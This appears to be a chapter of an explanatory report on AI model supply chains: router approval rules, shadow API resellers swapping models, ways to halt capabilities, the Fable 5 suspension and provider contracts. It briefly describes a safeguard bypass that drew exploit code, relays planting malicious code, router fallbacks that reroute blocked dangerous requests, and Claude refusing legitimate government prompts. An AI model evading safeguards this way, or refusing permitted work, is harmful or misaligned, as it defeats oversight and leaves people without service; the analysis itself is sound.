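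With a safety identifier on every request, a reviewer can count the flags for each user. The three misusers would have about 18 each. If false alarms fell at random, only about 20 other users would have more than one flag, and probably none more than two. False alarms aren't random, because a nurse on a poisons ward will set off the classifier every day. But a reviewer can check a few dozen people much more easily than 2,000 separate messages, and the provider can then block the three misusers without disabling the key.

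*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that OpenAI offers customers such an identifier for use in investigations. It describes the identifier as something customers can supply and doesn't list it among OpenAI's conditions for routers.

The identifier is reliable only if the intermediary assigns it carefully and honestly. A careless router might create a new code for every session, so that no user collects more than a few flags. A dishonest one might spread a valuable customer's requests over hundreds of codes. The provider can't easily detect either practice. A banned user can also open another account with the same router and get a new code, or move to a different router, whose codes won't match the first one's. Only the intermediaries can deal with that, by making accounts harder to open and investigating the people who open them.

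### OpenAI's approval rule

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required advance review and approval of any service that lets third parties use its models directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies the rule to what it calls model-access intermediary platforms and to any equivalent service. OpenAI gave routers and AI gateways as examples when it announced the rule on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements, including any express permissions, continue to apply. A host that already has written permission from OpenAI to sell its models presumably doesn't need new approval.

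EconoTimes reports that an approved service must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, act on what it finds and align enforcement across its services. Huxiu interprets the last duty much more broadly, to mean that a user banned from one router may not use another. A router can easily apply a ban across its own services, but unrelated routers would have to share something that identifies the person, such as an email address or a payment card. The usage policy contains the approval requirement but none of these duties, so an applicant will have to find out from OpenAI which interpretation is right.

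A product that only uses OpenAI's models to power its own features doesn't need approval. If Provider B were OpenAI, the router that handles the pharmacy firm's busy-hour traffic would need approval, but the pharmacy firm would not unless it began selling pharmacies direct access to the model to use however they liked. An exempt product still has to follow the rest of the policy, including its rules on medical uses.

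The policy's change log helps to explain the exemption. OpenAI used to review the applications that developers built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. That works reasonably well when the developer is OpenAI's direct customer, because the developer decides what the product is for, writes its instructions and can answer questions about its users. But somebody who gets direct access through a router can write their own instructions and attach their own tools, and OpenAI may not know they exist. The new rule brings back advance approval for this kind of access, where monitoring works worst.

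The rule doesn't exactly fit the shared-key problem. A general chat app is exempt as long as chatting is its own feature, even though it can let 100,000 people type almost anything through one key. OpenAI would have as much trouble picking out three of the app's users as three of a router's. A rule aimed at the shared-key problem would require safety identifiers from every large customer, whatever it sells.

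### Safety, revenue and anonymity

According to Huxiu, OpenAI defends the rule by arguing that a model has two layers of protection. One is trained into the model and stays with it wherever it is used. The other comes from the systems and people around the model, through measures such as monitoring, investigation and bans, which an intermediary can lack or weaken.

The second layer matters more as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that its Astra model, given the right tools, can find new security flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems. If a router sells access to a model with that ability to people it can't identify, and nobody follows up on the flags, the model's refusals are the only protection left.

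Intermediaries can also be the attackers. Huxiu reports that *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid relays bought from online shops and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into what they passed on, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. A relay can read and change everything that goes through it, so a coding assistant that runs whatever comes back is highly vulnerable. Requiring approval would give OpenAI a reason to check who runs a relay before the relay sells anything. The worst sellers won't apply, so OpenAI will still have to find and close the accounts they use.

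The suspicion that OpenAI is protecting its revenue comes partly from relays that undercut its prices. Some relays draw on pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts, and Huxiu puts their prices at 5% to 30% of OpenAI's. The Huxiu article argues that the lost sales matter to OpenAI and that approved routers will do some of OpenAI's policing at their own expense. The same policy update spells out OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to train competing models. OpenAI gives a safety reason, that training on outputs can pass on abilities without the safeguards, but the ban plainly helps it commercially too.

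None of this shows that the safety reason is a pretext. Closing a stolen account protects its owner, OpenAI's income and the public. The critics would have a much better argument if OpenAI turned down a router that pays full price, keeps good records, investigates misuse and sells at a loss to win customers from OpenAI.

The worry that large routers will gain an advantage is better founded. Any company can add an identifier to each request in an afternoon, but a company of three people can't easily investigate misuse at night and at weekends. OpenRouter offers more than 300 models, and in August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced that it was buying OpenRouter, for a reported $7.5 billion. Huxiu considers OpenRouter the best placed to pass the review and expects approval to protect such companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI has promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and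 to keep it consistent and proportionate, but according to the article it hasn't explained how. OpenAI could ease the problem by publishing its criteria and asking less of a router with 500 customers than of one with five million.

Anonymity is the hardest of the three objections to answer. In May 2026 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun launched b.ai, a router that lets people log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. It had more than two million users by July. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models. That is perhaps too quick, because a wallet address could supply the stable code that a safety identifier needs. But a banned user can create another wallet in seconds, so to make a ban last, b.ai would have to ask for something harder to replace, such as a phone number, a bank card or a deposit. A phone number or bank card reveals who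 the user is, which is a real loss to a person whose government might punish them for what they asked. A deposit doesn't reveal this, but it shuts out people who can't afford it.

Anthropic's policy update of 12 November 2026 instead restricts access according to who the customer is, however the customer reaches the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that the update bars companies headquartered in regions Anthropic doesn't support, as well as companies that people or organisations in those regions control or mostly own. A safety identifier doesn't help enforce such a rule, because it tells users apart without showing who they are. Enforcement requires knowing who owns the customer, and when requests come through a router, probably only the router's operator can ask.

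### What unofficial resellers sell

Approval provides no information about what sellers who never apply are doing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested some of these sellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They define a shadow API as a service that sells access to well-known models using its own credentials, gets around the official providers' regional limits and doesn't disclose where its answers come from. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its suppliers, and Microsoft's Azure, so the results are not evidence about either.

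The researchers began with the published code of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

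They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular services between September and December 2025. That made 24 combinations of service and model, which they call endpoints. They sent the same questions, with the same settings, to each endpoint and to the official version of its model, and averaged three runs.

The largest gap, 47.21 percentage points, came on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly when the researchers bought it from Google, but about 37% through the three unofficial services. One question concerned a woman in labour who was bleeding heavily and asked to leave a hospital that wasn't equipped to treat her. The official model chose the right answer in all three runs, while all three services gave the same wrong answer every time. The same model also scored 40 to 43 points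 lower through the unofficial services on a test of legal reasoning, and one service's versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner did about 40 points worse than the official ones in a mathematics competition. Other endpoints came much closer to the official models. On tests of mathematics and science, another service scored only 2.64 points below them on average.

Unofficial versions of a model scored as more harmful than the official version on some tests and less harmful on others. On harmful requests disguised by reversing the letters, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, and the unofficial versions scored about 0.67. The lower scores may not mean the unofficial versions are safer, because a model that can't decode the reversed letters also can't give a harmful answer. On another kind of disguised request, GPT-5 mini's score was twice as high through one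 unofficial service as through the official one, though both scores were very low.

The researchers used a fingerprinting method to find out which model was answering. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and looked for the known model whose answers matched most closely. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. When they tried the method on models they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, testing 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

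Six of the 11 endpoints matched a model that was probably weaker than the one on sale, such as the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o mini. Four matched a newer or larger relative of the model on sale, and the last matched an earlier version of it. The figure therefore doesn't mean that all 11 were passing off cheap models as expensive ones.

Some of the matches are doubtful too. Fingerprinting identified two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, another small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 in a mathematics competition. A model of that size would surely have done much worse, so either a different model had replaced GPT-5 or the fingerprint was wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept that a fingerprint can support a claim of substitution but can't prove it.

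Gemini 2.5 Flash had the 47-point gap even though it passed the identity check, matching its fingerprint at all three services. The researchers suspect that the sellers ran the real model but limited its reasoning to save money. Huxiu instead blames extra filtering and limits on computing time. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The three services agreed with the official answers at almost exactly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, possibly because they share a supplier or because something in the test affected all three alike.

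So the audit is good evidence that buyers can't rely on these sellers, but weaker evidence of what the sellers were doing. It also covers only three services at one point in time, and the models are now old. The researchers found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### Why another model may answer

Even without fraud, a product can end up running on a model that nobody tested it on. The pharmacy firm arranged its own substitution when it set up the busy-hour fallback to Provider B. A provider may substitute a model as a safeguard, as Anthropic did when it sent Fable 5's biology questions to an older model. A router may pick a company that runs the right model at lower precision. The Gemini results suggest that a seller may also be able to keep the model but change its settings so much that the original tests no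 longer apply.

The firm may not notice any of these from the answer itself. A response usually includes a model name, but the last intermediary's software can insert any name. The firm's log may then record GPT-5 even when a different model answered.

Substitution also prevents monitoring. If a reseller takes a request meant for GPT-5 and sends it to an open model on its own machines, OpenAI never receives it, so its classifiers can't score the request, its reviewers can't read it, and banning the user has no effect. If a firm reports a dangerous answer, OpenAI will reply that it has no record of the request.

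Zhang and colleagues recommend buying from the official provider where possible. Otherwise, they suggest fingerprinting the endpoint with at least 24 questions before using it, comparing its accuracy over three or more separate sessions, and checking which legal entity runs it. Sellers can change models at any time, so buyers should resend a few of the fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. A close enough imitation would still pass, so passing doesn't prove that the model is genuine.

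The pharmacy firm already plans to send its assistant a fixed set of questions every day. It can also send them directly to Provider B and compare those answers with the ones that come back through the router. With each answer, it should record which company's server it contacted, which model it asked for and which model the response named. When a pharmacist reports that the assistant missed a dangerous interaction, the firm will at least know which company to ask first.

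## Who can stop a capability, and what happens downstream when they do?

Once the pharmacy firm has traced a dangerous answer to one of its two models, somebody has to decide how much to switch off. Blocking only that answer protects one pharmacist but may leave the fault in place for the next. Withdrawing the whole model stops the fault everywhere but also breaks products that were working properly.

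### From one answer to every customer

The table lists the ways to halt a capability, from narrowest to broadest. Each time starts from the decision to halt. The time for withdrawing a model version comes from a case in June 2026, and the others are rough estimates.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | Who else is affected | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Company running the model; application developer, before the user sees it | About a second with an existing classifier; days or weeks to build a new one | People whose harmless questions look similar | Yes, by adjusting the classifier |
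| One user | Deployer or application developer; provider, if it receives safety identifiers | Minutes | Colleagues who share the login | Yes |
| One tool | Application developer; the company running the model, for tools it operates itself | Minutes | Every user who relies on the tool | Yes |
| One fine-tuned model | Company running the tuning service; application developer, by no longer calling it | Minutes | All users of that product | Yes, unless somebody deletes the tuned weights |
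| One customer | Whichever company issued the access key | Minutes | All the customer's users, including the harmless ones | Yes, but the customer may have gone elsewhere |
| One model version | Base-model provider; each host, on its own machines | Under five hours | Every product that uses the version | Yes, though products may need new tests |
| All access | Base-model provider and its hosts together | Probably hours | Everyone | Yes, after serious disruption |

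Even the narrowest halt, the refusal of a single request, creates work for the developer. AWS tells customers who use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to treat refusals as a normal response, because the model refuses substantially more requests than earlier Claude models did. Some blocks cut an answer off partway, so a pharmacist might read that ibuprofen is usually safe and never see the warning about warfarin. The developer can prevent this by withholding each answer until it is complete.

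Switching off a tool is often the best response to a fault in the product, but Provider A usually can't do it. If the assistant starts reading the wrong customer's dispensing record, the firm can disconnect the record reader and leave the medicines database working. The model may then guess what the record contains, so the firm should test the assistant without the tool beforehand.

Providers' contracts usually let them suspend a customer. If the customer's requests carry no safety identifiers, suspending the whole account may be the narrowest halt the provider has.

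### Why nobody can recall published weights

Each halt in the table works because a company refuses to do something, such as run the model or accept a key. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without that company, and the maker has no list of the copies.

Suppose Provider B publishes a model and learns a month later that it gives useful help with nerve agents. Provider B can take down its download page, ask repositories to remove their copies, and ask hosting companies to stop serving the model. That would probably end most commercial use. It wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the dangerous ability would have good reason to keep theirs. Releasing a safer version wouldn't solve this either, because nobody has to install it.

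The EU's AI Act provides for recalls of general-purpose models, but a recall order doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded. The shutdown duty in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only the copies a developer controlled.

### The teddy bear that lost its model

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of Kumma and several other AI toys. According to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), the bear told testers where to find knives and how to find and light matches. When testers raised sexual subjects, it discussed them in depth, including bondage and other fetishes. Gizmodo reports that the testers were surprised by how readily it expanded on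 a single topic they had introduced. Most small children wouldn't raise sexual subjects, but a child could easily ask about matches.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of PIRG's report. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18, and said that it monitors developers and enforces its rules. Since the suspension came after the report, either OpenAI's monitoring had missed these conversations or nobody had acted on what it found.

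The suspension cut FoloToy off from OpenAI's models, but only FoloToy could take the bear out of shops or make it suitable for children. FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys from sale and began a safety audit. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* quotes FoloToy's statement of 25 November, which describes a week of review and testing, stronger content moderation and a gradual return to sale. FoloToy also pointed out that it was the only one of the three start-ups named in PIRG's report to suspend sales.

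Reports conflict about which model the bear used when it returned to sale. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 in the web portal where owners choose Kumma's AI, and concluded that the suspension was apparently over. Gizmodo found the company's website still advertising GPT-4o. The news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, also found the bear on sale again. MustShareNews found that the website now listed Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism's *Bear Market* adds that neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered its request for comment.

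It is unclear whether OpenAI restored access, because the website may be out of date and the menu option may not work. If FoloToy did move to Coze, OpenAI's halt lasted, but the bear kept talking to children through another company's model. Whether that was any safer depended on FoloToy's new safeguards.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

OpenAI cut off one developer because of what its product did, but in June 2026 every developer using Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model, regardless of product.

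Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

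The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) published the log of a script that called the model about once a minute in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The script got its last answer just before 9:58pm and its first error at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message included an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

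Intermediaries also had to cut off access to the model. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). APIYI (2026), a reseller that apparently got the model through AWS, paused its own supply at 10:25pm Eastern time, 26 minutes after Willison first received an error. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told users of its router that it didn't know if or when the model would return.

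The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model to its direct customers the next day. Anthropic promised to restore access through cloud hosts as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The broadest halt took less than five hours, while the narrow one that replaced it took more than two weeks. A company in a hurry will tend to use whatever halt it already has, even if it affects far more people than necessary.

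If Anthropic had known its users' nationality, it could have kept the model running for Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based controls.

### When a router keeps answering

Routers exist partly to keep products working when a model fails, but they can also do this when someone has stopped the model on purpose. By default, OpenRouter switches only between companies that offer the same model. It moves to a different model only if the developer has listed one.

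Once a developer has listed fallback models, any error can trigger a switch to the next one by default, including downtime or a moderation flag, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. One example in the documentation lists Claude Sonnet first and MythoMax 13B, a small open-weight model, second. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes another large router that also switches whenever a request returns an error, unless the developer changes the setting.

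Suppose somebody asks Provider A's model how to make a nerve agent and a classifier blocks the request. The router receives an error and sends the same question to the next model on its list. If that model answers, Provider A's halt has only briefly delayed the answer, and the user may not know about it.

Switching models after a refusal can also be sensible. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, recommends it to Vercel's customers because Fable's new classifiers may block routine coding and debugging. Zheng suggests two other Claude models as backups, and Anthropic itself sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Whether a backup is acceptable depends on whether it has the ability that the halt was meant to stop. Opus 4.8 was acceptable because it couldn't do everything Fable 5 could. But Kumma was dangerous because it gave a small child a chatbot that would discuss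 almost anything, and many models could power such a chatbot.

Routers could handle this better if they could distinguish a deliberate halt from a breakdown. That would have been hard in June. The error in Willison's log was coded "not found", as a mistyped model name might be, and only the message text showed that the model was unavailable for everyone. APIYI's customers saw an error about too many failed attempts, which looks like a technical fault. With a separate code for safety halts, a router could stop and let the developer decide what to do.

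The pharmacy firm doesn't have to wait for such a code. It can restrict its busy-hour fallback to the one error that means Provider A is short of capacity. If Provider A withdraws the tuned model, blocks an answer or suspends the account, the firm's software should show the pharmacist an error instead of calling Provider B.

### How long a halt takes

The time to halt a capability is the total time it takes to detect that something is wrong, trace it to a user or component, decide what to do, and apply the halt everywhere the capability is in use. The harm done in the meantime is roughly that time multiplied by the number of dangerous answers per hour.

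Suppose the firm releases a new version of its tuned model at 8am on a Monday, and it misses some interactions with blood thinners. The pharmacies are open from 8am to 6pm and together send 200 questions an hour. One answer in 200 is now dangerous, so the pharmacies receive one dangerous answer an hour.

| Stage | What happens | Opening hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A pharmacist spots a missed interaction at noon on Tuesday and reports it | 14 |
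| Attribution | The firm checks its logs, rules out the medicines database and Provider B, and finds the fault in the new version at 3pm | 3 |
| Decision | The manager who can switch the assistant off is travelling and approves it at 5pm | 2 |
| Propagation | The firm's servers stop calling the tuned model, and the last open sessions close after 12 minutes | 0.2 |

By then the assistant has given about 19 dangerous answers. A perfect off switch would have prevented almost none of them, because propagation accounts for only 12 minutes of the delay. Running the firm's fixed set of questions at 7:30 every morning would have caught the fault on Tuesday before the shops opened, if the set included one about a blood thinner. Letting the engineer on duty switch the assistant off first and look for the cause afterwards would have removed most of the other five hours. Together, these changes would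 have cut the dangerous answers to about ten. Asking the same questions before the release might have prevented them all.

Provider A would have been slower to find this fault, since it doesn't know which answers a pharmacist later found to be wrong. It may detect misuse much faster. If someone with a stolen pharmacy password asks about poisons at 2am, Provider A's classifier could flag the question within seconds. But Provider A then depends on the firm to identify the user. If nobody at the firm reads the warning until 9am, and the request carried no safety identifier, Provider A has to choose between leaving the account open for seven hours and cutting off every pharmacy on night duty.

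EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. The system covers OpenAI's own research jobs, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI can stop a customer's product that quickly. It also measures only propagation, the time between somebody giving the instruction and the output stopping. Using 35 seconds for propagation in the pharmacy example would save about 11 minutes and prevent an average of 0.2 dangerous answers.

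Another feature of Control Room would be more useful to the firm. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, output from OpenAI's most capable research models stops. A router with a list of backup models instead keeps returning answers when something goes wrong.

### What the pharmacies use in the meantime

An engineer will be much more willing to switch the assistant off quickly if the pharmacies can manage without it. The safest fallback is probably the medicines database that the assistant already uses. The firm can give pharmacists a search page where they type two medicines and read the database's entry, with no language model involved. Searching is slower than asking the assistant, but somebody has already checked the entries.

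The search page should run separately from the assistant, so that losing an API key doesn't disable both. It also needs its own way of opening a dispensing record, or the pharmacist won't know what else the customer takes. If the database fails too, the pharmacy needs a printed or locally stored reference and the phone number of a colleague who can advise. The assistant's window should show clearly that the assistant is off and link to the search page. Otherwise a busy pharmacist may keep retrying, or open a general chatbot that nobody has tested for this work.

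If the firm later lets the assistant review repeat prescriptions overnight, a halt could come halfway through a run. The software should queue every unfinished prescription for a pharmacist to check in the morning, and approve none of them by default. Pharmacies should also practise for a halt, perhaps by working without the assistant for an hour every few months, because staff who have used it daily for two years may have forgotten how long a manual check takes.

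A halt doesn't undo answers already given. In the example above, the firm would have to search its log for every question about blood thinners since Monday morning, and the pharmacies would have to phone the affected customers. Before switching the assistant back on, the firm should repeat its medicine tests and start with a few pharmacies.

### The case against strong upstream power

So far, companies that have halted products have had a safety reason. But a provider that can stop a dangerous product within minutes can stop a useful one just as fast, whether by mistake, under government pressure, or because it dislikes the customer.

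Halts do the most damage where people have come to depend on a model. Fable 5's customers could mostly move to Opus 4.8, so many lost quality rather than the whole service. If all access were halted, a hospital or an emergency line would have only the backup it had prepared. Even narrow safeguards can interfere with essential work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice or negligence.

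A cut-off can also be arbitrary. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that one narrow way around a safeguard shouldn't be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Developers could reasonably ask the same of Anthropic and OpenAI when those companies cut off their access. A small company that loses access to a model overnight may be out of business before anybody reviews the decision.

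The US military treated Anthropic's control over its model as a security risk. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and in early March the department formally designated Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. In a memorandum, an official cited the company's ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. The official also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working.

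Two courts reviewed two designations made under different laws. On 27 August the Californian court set one aside as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into the military's systems once Claude was running there. The version built for national security customers scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything. The usage policy was only a contract term, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce it, and Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

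On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives. Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

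The majority had a point about updates, because a customer that refuses new versions can keep the behaviour it tested but falls behind everyone who accepts them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the related argument that a military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a real prospect of new red lines.

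But this reasoning would fit almost any company that sells a closed model and keeps improving it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a department could stop buying from the company if it didn't trust it. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, and didn't cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the label.

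The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The panel decided that the department could lawfully exclude this supplier, but not whether AI companies in general should be able to halt their customers' products.

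Customers can protect themselves from a halt by keeping a second supplier ready or running a model on their own machines. The military's version of Claude already gives Anthropic no way to see or block an individual request. Giving other customers that arrangement would protect a hospital from an arbitrary halt, but it would also make it harder to stop a criminal, so a provider has good reason to reserve it for customers it has checked carefully.

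Advance notice would remove much of the harm for most other customers, and a provider can usually give it when the fault isn't urgent. The Department of War gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, while Fable 5's customers had a few hours at most, on a Friday evening.

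## What do providers' contracts require of the companies that build on them?

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI accept a contract, usually by clicking a button when they open an account, that lets the provider cut them off. The contract also divides some of the testing and monitoring between the two companies, and affects which one bears the loss if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover fees, suspension and liability, and incorporate a separate usage policy that lists forbidden uses and the precautions required for risky ones. OpenAI's services agreement has the same structure. *OpenAI Business Terms*, by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the current version took effect on 1 January 2026. It also reports that this version, much like the May 2025 one, limits liability to 12 months' fees, gives OpenAI three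 grounds for suspension and covers customers against intellectual-property claims.

In the table, an indemnity is a promise to defend the other company against an outsider's claim and pay what a court awards. "Silent" means the contract has no term on the matter.

| | Anthropic (terms and usage policy in force) | OpenAI (agreement of May 2025, usage policies of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use; silent on tests by Anthropic | Customer must evaluate whether outputs are accurate and suitable; silent on tests by OpenAI |
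| Duty to monitor end users | Silent, but customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Silent, but customer is responsible for its end users' activity |
| Flow-down | Customer's users must also follow Anthropic's policies; customer must warn them to check facts | Customer must not permit end users to break the rules |
| Human review in high-risk uses | Qualified person reviews advice and decisions; the person affected learns that AI was involved | Licensed professional takes part in tailored advice; a human reviews high-stakes actions |
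| Incident reporting | Customer reports a compromised or attacked account; silent on injuries | Customer reports unauthorised access; silent on injuries |
| Suspension and notice | For suspected violations, attacks, legal bars or a material rise in costs; reasonable efforts to give notice, with no minimum period | For violations, legal requirements or emergencies; reasonable efforts to give notice first, unless urgent |
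| Indemnity | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs or rule-breaking use | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; customer covers claims over its application, content or rule-breaking use |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; indemnities are exempt | The same, with further exemptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

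Neither company promises its customers a capability evaluation or a copy of the results. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI offered customers an independent auditor's report once a year, but the audit covered security controls, not the model's behavior.

A host can add its own duties, and AWS is more explicit about testing than either of the companies that train the models. A customer who uses AWS's AI services for consequential decisions, which include giving medical advice, must evaluate the risks and put in place suitable testing, human oversight and other safeguards. The customer must also tell AWS about its intended uses if AWS asks. AWS leaves the customer to judge what is suitable, including how many test questions are enough.

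When a company publishes a model's weights, a licence may be the only contract. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence written for ordinary software. The licence grants irrevocable permission to copy and modify the work, disclaims warranties, and leaves each user to decide whether the work suits their purpose.

### Anthropic's policy of November 2026

Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Headlines focused on a new ban on sustained and needless abuse of Claude. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, considers the ban the least important part for companies that build products on Claude, and directs them to the sections on surveillance, high-risk uses, machinery and deception.

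Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers who connect through the API, customers who buy Claude from cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products that contain Claude. Cornelißen points out that companies must still follow the policy if they buy through Bedrock or Google Cloud.

A pharmacist who uses an assistant built on Claude therefore has to follow a policy that they have probably never seen. Anthropic might struggle to sue the pharmacist for breach of contract, because a contract generally needs both sides to agree to it. Anthropic can instead suspend the firm that owns the account if it reasonably believes that any of the firm's users is breaking the rules.

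The policy names 11 high-risk areas, such as credit, housing, employment and medicine. The medical area covers diagnosis, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results to advise on side effects. A qualified person with the authority to change each such recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the result. The company must also make sure that whoever receives the advice knows AI helped produce it, though the disclosure doesn't have to name Claude.

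Anthropic doesn't define a meaningful review. A pharmacist who reads an answer, checks the record and changes the advice has clearly done one, but one who presses "approve" 200 times an hour probably hasn't. Anthropic would find it hard to tell these apart from its own logs.

The exclusions are broad. They cover general information about how a treatment works, as long as nobody applies it to a particular person, and internal research that isn't the final recommendation. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full, don't need human review, but approving only part of a claim does.

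These rules now apply to more companies. Under Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), they covered only outputs that consumers would see, so they would not have applied to a tool for professionals. They now cover anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic describes the duties themselves as unchanged, which seems right.

Anthropic makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for keeping its actions within the policy, including those taken through tools, browsers and connected systems. A company can't excuse a violation on the grounds that the agent acted on its own initiative. Beyond the high-risk rules, the policy doesn't specify how the company should prevent violations. It doesn't require the company to limit the agent's permissions, test its tools or record its actions.

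Anthropic's requirements are much more specific when a model controls machinery that could hurt somebody. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. A company therefore has to prepare for Anthropic withdrawing the model if it connects Claude to a robot arm, but not if it connects Claude to a pharmacy's dispensing records, even though the pharmacists may depend on it just as much.

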